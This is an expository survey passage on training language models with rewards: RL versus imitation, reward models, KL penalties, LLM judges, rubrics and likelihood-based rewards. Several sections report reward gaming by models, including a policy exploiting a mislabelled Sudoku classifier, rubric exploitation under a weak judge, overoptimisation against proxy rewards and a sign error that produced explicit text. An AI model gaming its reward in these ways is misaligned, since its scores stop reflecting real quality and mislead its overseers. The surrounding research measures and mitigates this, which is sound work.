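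A small model trained instead to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Imitation can introduce reasoning steps from another model, while RL can reinforce a step only after the model produces it itself.

Being "already in the base model" is a matter of degree, though. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every model can produce any possible text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually hit on a correct solution, but answer that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts. That is a fair answer for problems with a known result. But someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of 1,024 attempts is right. For that person, most of the value lies in raising the success rate from one attempt in 200 to three in four.

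Bansal and colleagues dispute the finding more directly. When they applied RL to their base model, its success rate rose for 32 attempts as well as for one. Sharpening appeared only when imitation came first, and they suggest that imitation narrows the model. This doesn't fit Yue and colleagues' maths experiments very well, since those also applied RL directly to base models. The difference in starting points is a more likely explanation. Bansal and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model early in pretraining, which fails at many problems even with 32 attempts, so RL has room to help. The models in the other study had seen far more text and could solve most problems given enough tries. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, and the base models in the other study often needed more than that to overtake the RL-trained ones.

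Sharpening may also depend on the RL method. Standard methods reward an answer for being right and ignore whether it resembles all the others. For *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for unusual answers. They averaged the network's internal numbers over each answer to get a vector $h$, and computed

$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

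where the sum runs over all the answers in the group and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The bonus is large when few other answers point in the same direction as $h$. On AIME problems, the model trained this way solved as many in 80 attempts as a model trained by standard RL did in 256, and it no longer fell behind the base model at large numbers of attempts. The bonus itself relies on pretraining, because it is the pretrained network's vectors that distinguish a new idea from a new wording.

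Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters with the methods of early 2025, and they left open whether longer RL training would change the result. Their findings are good evidence that RL, as practised then, mostly made models more reliable at producing solutions they could already reach, but weaker evidence of a permanent limit.

### Rewards without human language

A pretrained model also supplies the language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), two programs played a game that required them to exchange symbols about an object, and they learned only from the reward. Most of the codes they invented earned a nearly perfect reward, but people couldn't interpret them and they weren't compositional. In a compositional code, one symbol might mean "red" and another "square". A code in which symbol 7 means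 "red square" and symbol 12 means "red circle" can work just as well in the game, though it has no separate symbol for "red". The researchers made the codes more like human language by restricting how the programs communicated.

The reward in such a game depends only on whether the partner responds correctly, so programs can earn it with any code they share. Starting from human language helps, but training by reward can still pull them away from it. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes programs that learned to negotiate from examples of human negotiations. They became much better negotiators when they were trained to maximize the value of the deal instead of the likelihood of the human text, but the paper leaves making their sentences more varied "without diverging from human language" to future work.

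R1-Zero's mixing of languages was a milder case of drift. Its base model had been trained mostly on Chinese and English, and the reward for right answers did not favour either. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. A more general safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model's distribution, which is useful only if the starting model already writes readable text.

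### The case for learning from experience

The strongest advocates of RL see human text as a constraint that AI should outgrow. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook, argued that human data is approaching the limit of what it can teach, and that AI systems will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. DeepSeek's researchers give a similar reason for leaving imitation out of R1-Zero's training. They say that human solutions often omit the reflection and checking that would help a model, and that a model that only copies them can't find better methods that no person uses.

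R1-Zero and the small model trained by Bansal and colleagues both improved a great deal during RL without worked solutions to copy. But a system learns from experience only if some of its early attempts go better than others. The rules of Go ensure this from the first random game, whereas every successful language example here started from a model that had already learned to predict human text. When a model had effectively no chance of producing the full answer at the start, it never did so through RL, although partial credit got one such model part of the way.

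Learning from experience also requires the system to observe a result, and it often can't observe how a condolence note affects its reader.

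## Scores learned from human judgement

Nobody can write a formula for a good condolence note, but most people who read two notes can say which one they would rather receive. Developers collect such choices and train a network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores every answer the language model writes during reinforcement learning (RL). *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an essay about one person's trial of the method, explains that people won't give the millions of ratings RL needs, but a neural network can learn to predict their ratings from a few thousand examples.

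### From comparisons to a number

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's writing changed, so the researchers asked people to pick the best of several texts instead.

To turn choices into a score, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and the gap between two numbers determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

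$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the other one, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose two notes have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. The predicted probability that a reader prefers the first is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the reader prefers the first and 1.31 if not. Training raises the reward of the preferred note and lowers the reward of the other, by more when the reader's choice had a low predicted probability.

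This is the log score used in pretraining, applied to people's choices instead of their words, so the best predictions again match the true frequencies. If 70% of readers prefer the first note, its score should exceed the second's by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Only the differences between scores matter, so researchers can set the zero point anywhere.

The model assumes that all answers lie on a single scale. If half of all readers love a line about heaven and the other half hate it, the note gets the same reward with or without the line, even though every reader prefers one version to the other.

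A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs this way because scoring text requires an understanding of language. Both the reward model and the model whose text it scores therefore come from pretraining.

### Happy endings and copied sentences

Researchers had already used this method to teach programs to play simple video games from people's choices between short clips. Ziegler and colleagues were probably the first to demonstrate it fully with a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

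In the style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book for 24 tokens, and labellers picked the happiest or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. After the model was trained with 5,000 of these choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. The reinforcement learning stage used 2 million continuations, or 400 for each of the 5,000 human choices.

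The researchers also tried scoring text with a ready-made classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the model trained on their own choices to the one trained with the classifier 77% of the time. The classifier measured something close to happiness in fiction, but its score was evidently a poor substitute for asking people directly.

The method worked less well for summaries. Trained on 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, the model learned to copy. When summarising Reddit posts, it copied 71% of its sentences whole, and for news articles it copied 98%. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. But they preferred the output of a program that copied the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries.

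Copying did make the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each of the two datasets, 26 and 29 of the tuned model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so the reward favoured copying. That doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers saved time by checking mainly whether the sentences appeared in the original. If so, the reward model predicted the labellers' choices well, but the labellers weren't judging the quality the researchers had in mind.

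### Reward model against ROUGE

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues took more care over the labelling in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with the researchers. Their public dataset has 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from the models trained on feedback writing longer summaries. After correcting for length, the preference rate for a 6.7-billion-parameter version was still about 65%.

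Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward model with ROUGE, the word-matching score. The reward model predicted people's preferences better, and people preferred summaries optimised for it to those optimised for ROUGE. One likely reason is that the reward model scores a summary using the original post rather than a reference summary, so a good paraphrase doesn't lose marks for using different words.

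The method doesn't always work, however. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes how its author collected about 7,400 ratings of tunes written by a model and trained on them. In a blind test, the tuned model's pieces won only 93 of 210 comparisons. The author suspects there were too few ratings. An earlier attempt had failed because the borrowed code gave a score of −1 to any text without a full stop near the start. The rule makes sense for English sentences, but music notation rarely has full stops, so every tune got the same score.

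### How often raters agree

A reward model's scores can't be more certain than the human judgements it learns from. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) collects some of the figures below from other papers.

| Judgement | Who | Agreement | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiest of four continuations (Ziegler) | Two labellers | 38% | 25% |
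| Happiest of four continuations (Ziegler) | Two researchers | 62% | 25% |
| Best of four Reddit summaries (Ziegler) | Two labellers | 46% | 25% |
| Better of two summaries (Stiennon) | Two researchers | 73% | 50% |
| Better of two summaries (Stiennon) | Labeller and researcher | 77% | 50% |
| Answers to instructions (InstructGPT) | Two labellers | 72% | 50% |
| Chat answers (Bai and colleagues) | Labeller and researcher | 63% | 50% |

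A reward model can match one person's choices more often than the 73% of the time that two people agree. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular answer with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 0.73 when $p$ is about 0.84. A perfect reward model would always predict the more popular answer, so it would match any one person 84% of the time. Collecting more ratings averages out random disagreement, but when people want different things, as with the line about heaven, it only measures the split more precisely.

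### What the base model still contributes

RL that only raises the reward can ruin the writing. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model this way to write happy text, one continuation began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They prevented this by charging the model for moving away from its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training, the goal is to make this as large as possible:

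$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The goal is the average over $\pi$ of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

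$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second disappears only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so that is the best policy.

Suppose the starting model gives a stock phrase a probability of 0.30 and a better sentence 0.03. Their rewards are 0 and 1, respectively, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The stock phrase keeps its weight of 0.30, while the better sentence's weight rises to $0.03\times e^{2}$, or about 0.22. The better sentence was a tenth as likely as the stock phrase and is now about three-quarters as likely. If every other answer also has a reward of 0, dividing by $Z$ gives the final probabilities in the middle row below.

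| $\beta$ | Final probability of the stock phrase | Final probability of the better sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 99.9% |

If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the answer's reward. Real models never give exactly zero, but with a reward of 1 and $\beta=0.5$, an answer with a probability of $10^{-20}$ still ends up below $10^{-19}$. This is another reason coverage matters before RL begins.

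Taking logarithms shows what has become of corpus likelihood:

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log\pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

The ideal policy ranks answers by their reward plus $\beta$ times their log-likelihood under the starting model. Each nat of log-likelihood is worth $\beta$ units of reward, so likelihood remains part of the objective after pretraining. The starting model has often been trained further than the base model. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries, so the likelihood in their penalty reflected both the large pretraining corpus and those summaries.

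In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a coding error accidentally separated the two terms. It reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the reward model scored lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. The penalty is part of the total reward, so its sign was presumably reversed twice and ended up unchanged. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model soon came to write only such text, however innocent the opening.

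Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayesian updating. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence about what people want, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Everyone who asked for a condolence note in the same words would then get the same note. Korbak and colleagues also argue that the method succeeds because it stays close to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. That seems too strong, because the reward defines how the target differs from the starting model, and with a constant reward the two are identical.

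In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) also reports that using human preferences from the start of pretraining tends to work better than using them only in fine-tuning. One method scores the text in the corpus and trains the model to imitate it given its score. This uses the scorer earlier in training, but someone still has to build it.

### Too much of a good score

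With every step, the policy gets better at scoring highly on the reward model, including where the reward model is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human judges would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the results, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

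As optimisation went on, the score from the small reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the true score peaks at 1.25 when the small reward model picks from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers to pick from, the true score falls to 1.16, though the chosen answers look better than ever to the small model.

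Gao and colleagues guessed the first formula from data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

The fall in the true score matters more than the gap between the two scores, because simple noise can't explain it. In the bell-curve model of score and quality, choosing a higher score always raises the expected quality. Gao and colleagues prove the same for a reward that equals the true one plus independent normal noise. The errors must therefore be larger or more systematic in the unusual text that optimisation reaches.

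The KL penalty helped less than its theory might suggest. It limits how far the policy moves, whether that movement is useful or exploits the reward model. In these experiments, it let the policy score higher on the small reward model at a given distance from the initial policy, but it didn't raise the true reward any more than stopping early would have. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws the same practical conclusion, though Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

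These results are from GPT-3's generation of models, and a model supplied the "true" score. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. That study also used GPT-4's preferences in place of people's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still cites Gao and colleagues' study as its closest forerunner.

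### A reward that is right 99.3% of the time

A model can game a learned score even when that score is highly accurate on test examples. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) studied this with Sudoku grids, whose validity a program can check. They trained a small model to complete a grid from its beginning. Its reward came from a classifier that had learned from a million labelled grids to tell valid ones from invalid ones. The researchers had deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid. These grids all ended in 7, and no others in the data did.

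The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. RL trained the policy to exploit this mistake, and about 85% of its grids eventually ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid at any point in training. A model trained only on likelihood, using the same data with the same wrong labels, completed 74.7% of grids correctly.

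Grids ending in 7 were too rare in the test set to affect accuracy much, but RL made them common. The likelihood model learned from the same 500 errors, but only in proportion to their frequency, one in a thousand of its examples.

Pang and colleagues chose the value of $\beta$ that gave the highest reward, which makes this kind of failure more likely. Their networks were also tiny, so the experiment doesn't measure how often large models fail this way. It does show that a reward model with few errors can do more than a little harm.

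### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a language model to do the scoring, with instructions such as "choose the more helpful answer". This needs no new training, and the judge can generate an explanation for its choice. According to the review of earlier work in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat, which is about as often as people agree with each other. The review also notes that the order of the answers can affect a judge's choice, and that judges favour their own writing. Later work traced this second bias to how familiar a text is to the judge. If that is right, such a judge is again partly scoring text by its likelihood.

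Judges can also be consistent without being right. In one study the review mentions, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

Recent results on open-ended writing are mixed. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the marks that people and language models gave to stories written by people. The rank correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.01 for surprise. For seven other qualities, the correlations were statistically significant but weak.

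*LitReview Arena* (2026) had experts and a judge model from the Qwen family compare literature reviews. The experts ranked human-written reviews first. On overall usefulness, the judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's a rating of 2,490. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model rescaled so that each 400-point gap multiplies the odds by ten. Taken literally, these ratings put the odds that the judge would prefer a GPT-5.2 review to a human one at about 280,000 to 1. The judge did better on the more checkable task of deciding whether a review covered the expected papers, where its correlation with the experts was 0.55.

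Two other studies, both with small samples, favour the judges. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between AI-written research reports, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The judge matched the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports agreement of about 77% on the likely impact of research proposals and 72% on their originality, based on about 60 judgements each.

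The sharpest disagreement was in LitReview Arena, where a judge compared human writing with a model's. A bias towards model-like text would matter less when both texts come from models. But training a model on such a judge's scores would push it further towards the style the judge already favours, and the judge couldn't detect the problem.

### Rubrics

A judge has an easier job if someone first breaks quality into specific questions. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight $w_k$. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, so $s_k$ is 1 or 0, and the reward is

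$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for the condolence note might give 2 points for naming the dead man, 3 for expressing sympathy and 5 for recalling something particular about him. A note that does only the first two earns 5 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.5. Adding a memory raises the reward to 1, even if the model invented it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with rewards based on rubrics. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the model's answers against the same rubrics.

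With the weak judge, the reward rose much faster than the three models' marks. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that all three models rejected. On medical questions this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. In the most common error, a criterion had two requirements and the judge accepted it when only one was met.

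The rubrics themselves were also a problem, which a better judge didn't solve. When the three models compared answers to medical questions using the rubric, they preferred those of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. This is understandable, since it is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong.

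These final verdicts also came from models, which may score long answers lower than patients would. But each of the three models agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then compared the probabilities the same model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the point where the three models' marks peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

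Researchers are studying this kind of gaming and trying to prevent it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a policy begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder to tailor answers to a fixed list, but the method can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

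### Critics that look for one fault

A scorer can check a text for its most likely mistake instead of checking everything. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *RLAC* (2026), one model writes a text and a second, the critic, names one thing that is probably wrong with it. An outside program, the validator, checks the claim. The critic earns 1 if the fault is real and 0 if it isn't, and the writer gets the opposite score. A text has no faults if its worst point passes, so with a perfect critic, one check per text would be enough.

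The researchers tested this on short biographies, with a validator that compared facts with Wikipedia. For eight-sentence biographies by a model with 8 billion parameters, training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for the researchers' method. Training with a general reward model reached 72.3%.

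The critic resembles the distinguisher in adversarial training, but it wins only if the validator confirms the fault it reports. The method therefore works only where such a validator exists. Wu and colleagues tested it on biographies and computer code.

The table applies Jason Wei's five conditions for tasks that are easy to check to each of these methods, on the evidence above.

| Method | Agreed truth | Fast | At scale | Low noise | Graded |
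|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compare answers | Partly | No | No | Only when averaged | As a ranking |
| Reward model | No more than its raters | Yes | Yes | Only near the texts it learned from | Yes |
| Language model as judge | No | Yes | Yes | Varies with the task | Yes |
| Rubric and judge | For single criteria, not for the whole list | Yes | Yes | With a strong judge | Yes |
| Critic and validator | For facts and code | Yes | Yes | If the validator is reliable | Pass or fail, averaged over attempts |

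Unlike people, the automatic methods all meet the conditions of speed and scale. Only the critic's method also has an agreed truth, which comes from Wikipedia or from running the code. A critic might well object that the condolence note's line about heaven will upset this particular colleague, but no validator could check that objection.

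## Turning likelihood back into a reward

Scorers trained on human judgement all need something from outside the model, such as people's choices, a written rubric or a source of facts. Likelihood needs only a model and some text, so several groups have tried to build a reward from it. Some derive the reward from a trained model's probabilities. Others reward reasoning that makes a human-written answer more probable, or apply reinforcement learning (RL) to the pretraining corpus.

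### A reward hidden in the logits

Ordinary RL starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it, while inverse RL infers the reward from behaviour. For example, if a driver takes a longer road every day to avoid a toll, she presumably values the money more than the time.

Behaviour alone can't settle what the reward is. If every action earned zero, every behaviour would be equally good, including hers. Researchers therefore add an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that a person in situation $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

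$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the action value, which is the reward for the action plus the value of everything that can follow it. Under this assumption, people usually choose well, and mistakes that lose more value are rarer.

The formula is the same as the softmax that turns a language model's logits into probabilities. Yongchang Hao's 2023 thesis and a paper by Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Generalist Reward Models*, both use this match to read the logits as action values. The value of a text so far is then $V(s)=\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$. The reward for a token is its action value minus the value of the text it leads to:

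$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')$$

Hao subtracts the largest logit at the next step, and $V$ is a smoothed version of that maximum. Computing this reward requires no ratings or further training.

Suppose that after "I am so" a model gives "sorry" a logit of 2 and "happy" a logit of 1. The only options after "sorry" are "for", with a logit of 1.5, and "about", with a logit of 0.5, so the value after "sorry" is 1.81. The reward for "sorry" is $2-1.81=0.19$. If the value after "happy" is 0.90, the reward for "happy" is 0.10.

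Adding 1 to both logits after "sorry" leaves the model's predictions exactly the same, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But it lowers the reward for "sorry" to −0.81, well below the reward for "happy". Both sets of logits give the same next-token training loss, so the reward for a single token is partly arbitrary.

The total for a complete answer doesn't have this problem. Each $V$ in the middle of the text appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the value after the last token is zero, the sum for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

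$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=\log \pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

The second term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the hidden reward ranks answers by the probability the model already assigned them. A policy that only maximized this reward would write the most probable answer. For Stahlberg and Byrne's translation model, that answer was empty more than half the time.

A KL penalty prevents this extreme, but what remains is simple. Putting the log-likelihood into the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ gives

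$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Setting $\beta=1$ squares each answer's probability and rescales the results, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature over whole answers.

*Generalist Reward Models* reports that its reward did better than existing methods that use a language model as a judge, and that it could surpass reward models trained for the purpose. The paper also proves a better error bound for a model trained with RL on this reward than for the original model. These results are consistent with the algebra, because sharpening helps when good answers are already the likeliest, as it did for the chess networks that played better than the people they imitated. Good answers are more often the likeliest in a model that developers have already tuned on good answers. In *Likelihood-Based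 Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) review other work on models that reward themselves and similarly conclude that such training can sharpen what the base model covers but can't add information.

### Whether web text shows good behaviour

Inverse RL treats common behaviour as valuable, so it needs a corpus in which people mostly write well for their purposes. On ordinary web text, it correctly gives a low reward to scattered errors such as misspellings, because most writers avoid them.

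Using log-likelihood as a reward fails when most writers share an error. If four pages in five repeat a medical myth and the fifth corrects it, the myth gets a reward 1.4 higher than the truth. Cookie notices and copyright lines would also get high rewards because they are among the most predictable sentences on web pages, but their predictability isn't evidence that readers especially like them.

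A less obvious problem is that inverse RL treats a rare sentence as one that writers valued less. In the earlier example of a condolence note, the model gave "am so sorry for your loss" a probability of 0.002. A sentence about how the dead man used to hum while he did the accounts might have a probability of $10^{-20}$, so inverse RL assigns the stock phrase about 40 more units of reward. But most writers never considered the sentence about humming, since it wasn't true of the person they were writing about, and the one who did write it may have thought it the best line in the note.

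A developer could keep only good letters in the corpus, or use a model tuned on good letters. This would make the inferred reward more trustworthy, but someone would have to judge the letters first.

### Rewarding reasoning with a human answer

A model's likelihood for human-written text contains outside information, unlike its likelihood for its own text. This suggests another reward for questions that come with a human reference answer. The model writes some reasoning and then an answer. A program replaces that answer with the reference and computes the probability the model assigns to it after the reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference more probable earns a higher reward, and nobody has to check the model's own answer.

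Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, first released in 2025, call their version VeriFree. For a question $x$, reasoning $z$ and reference answer $y^*$, the reward is

$$r(z)=\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

If only one string of tokens counts as right, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from an exact check of the answer. Suppose some reasoning leaves the model with a 30% chance of writing the right answer. A checker would reward it with 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives the average, 0.3, every time, which removes the noise from sampling an answer.

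Each update also trains the model on the reference answer itself, with a weight equal to the reward. VeriFree is therefore partly imitation.

Zhou and colleagues trained three base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. They compared VeriFree with RL that used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether each answer matched the reference. The scores below are percentages on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam.

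| Base model | Before RL | VeriFree | RL with a verifier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 33.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.5 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.8 | 67.2 | 65.9 |

VeriFree did about as well as training with the verifier, and it didn't need a second model. Training with all the maths questions removed still improved the 8-billion-parameter model's maths, so the model learned more than the answers in the dataset. The models may also have learned how to answer exam questions, which base models often do badly even when they have learned the material.

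The training set contained only questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens. Even a short answer can be written correctly in several ways. If the reference is "8/5" and the reasoning arrives at "1.6", the model may give "8/5" a low probability, so good reasoning receives a low reward. Adding equivalent forms to the references improved maths scores only slightly, which suggests the problem is minor for short answers.

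*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) handles this differently. The model writes an answer, and the reward is the expected probability that it then produces the reference answer. A model that has just written "1.6" should give "8/5" a higher probability than one that has written "7". The paper reports good results on mathematical and other questions. However, the reward depends on the model recognising that two answers agree, so the model does part of a judge's job.

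### Why long answers need the logarithm

A condolence note is much longer than seven tokens. Suppose a reference has 200 tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.50 after one piece of reasoning and 0.55 after a better one. The probability of the whole reference rises from about $6\times10^{-61}$ to about $10^{-52}$. The better reasoning made the reference nearly 200 million times as likely, but both rewards are effectively zero. The logarithms of the two probabilities are about −139 and −120, which differ enough for training to use easily.

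Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several such rewards, using models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They used two collections of maths problems with short answers and two collections of tasks with long answers, one of general instructions and one of mathematical proofs. VeriFree's reward and exact checking stopped working on the long answers. Only the log probability performed well in all their settings.

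On the maths problems, models trained with the different likelihood rewards had similar success rates, slightly above RL with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. But models trained on the plain probability or on exact right-or-wrong checks had much higher perplexity on the reference answers than models trained only to imitate those answers. Training on the log-probability avoided this problem. The plain probability's poor result is expected, because it is the linear score, which Gneiting and Raftery showed rewards overconfidence.

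On long answers, the log-probability reward worked mostly by reverting to ordinary imitation. It did about as well as imitation with no reasoning at all, and the models reached that level by cutting their reasoning to almost nothing. Keeping the reasoning long, with a reward for length or a KL penalty, made performance worse.

The logarithm may encourage this. Suppose a model gives the reference a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half when it reasons, but always 0.4 when it doesn't. Reasoning gives a higher average probability, 0.5 against 0.4, but a lower average logarithm, −1.20 against −0.92. A model that reasons unreliably can therefore raise its reward by not reasoning. On the maths problems, reasoning also became shorter at first but later recovered, perhaps because learning to reason well raised the reward.

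Another objection to the log reward, from Zhou and colleagues, is that it trains the model on the reference answer with full weight, however bad the reasoning was. If the reasoning ends with a total of 7 apples and the reference says 6, the model learns to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7. VeriFree gives such cases very little weight. The objection is reasonable, and Zhou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which related log-based methods did worse than a verifier. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the log reward had no general disadvantage on short answers, and VeriFree learns nothing from long answers because its weights are so low.

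### Predicting the next chapter

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) applied a similar idea to fiction, which has no answer key. A model receives condensed information about a story so far and writes a plan for the next chapter. A separate, fixed model then measures how much the plan helps it predict the chapter the author wrote. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this makes it possible to train a model to reason using a collection of unlabelled books.

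The reward depends on the percentage by which the plan lowers perplexity:

$$1-\frac{\text{PPL}(\text{chapter}\mid\text{story, plan})}{\text{PPL}(\text{chapter}\mid\text{story})}$$

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 12.0 to 11.7, the improvement is only 2.5%, but over a chapter of 1,000 tokens it makes the author's exact words about 100 billion times as likely. Comparing the two perplexities also cancels much of the difference between predictable and unpredictable authors.

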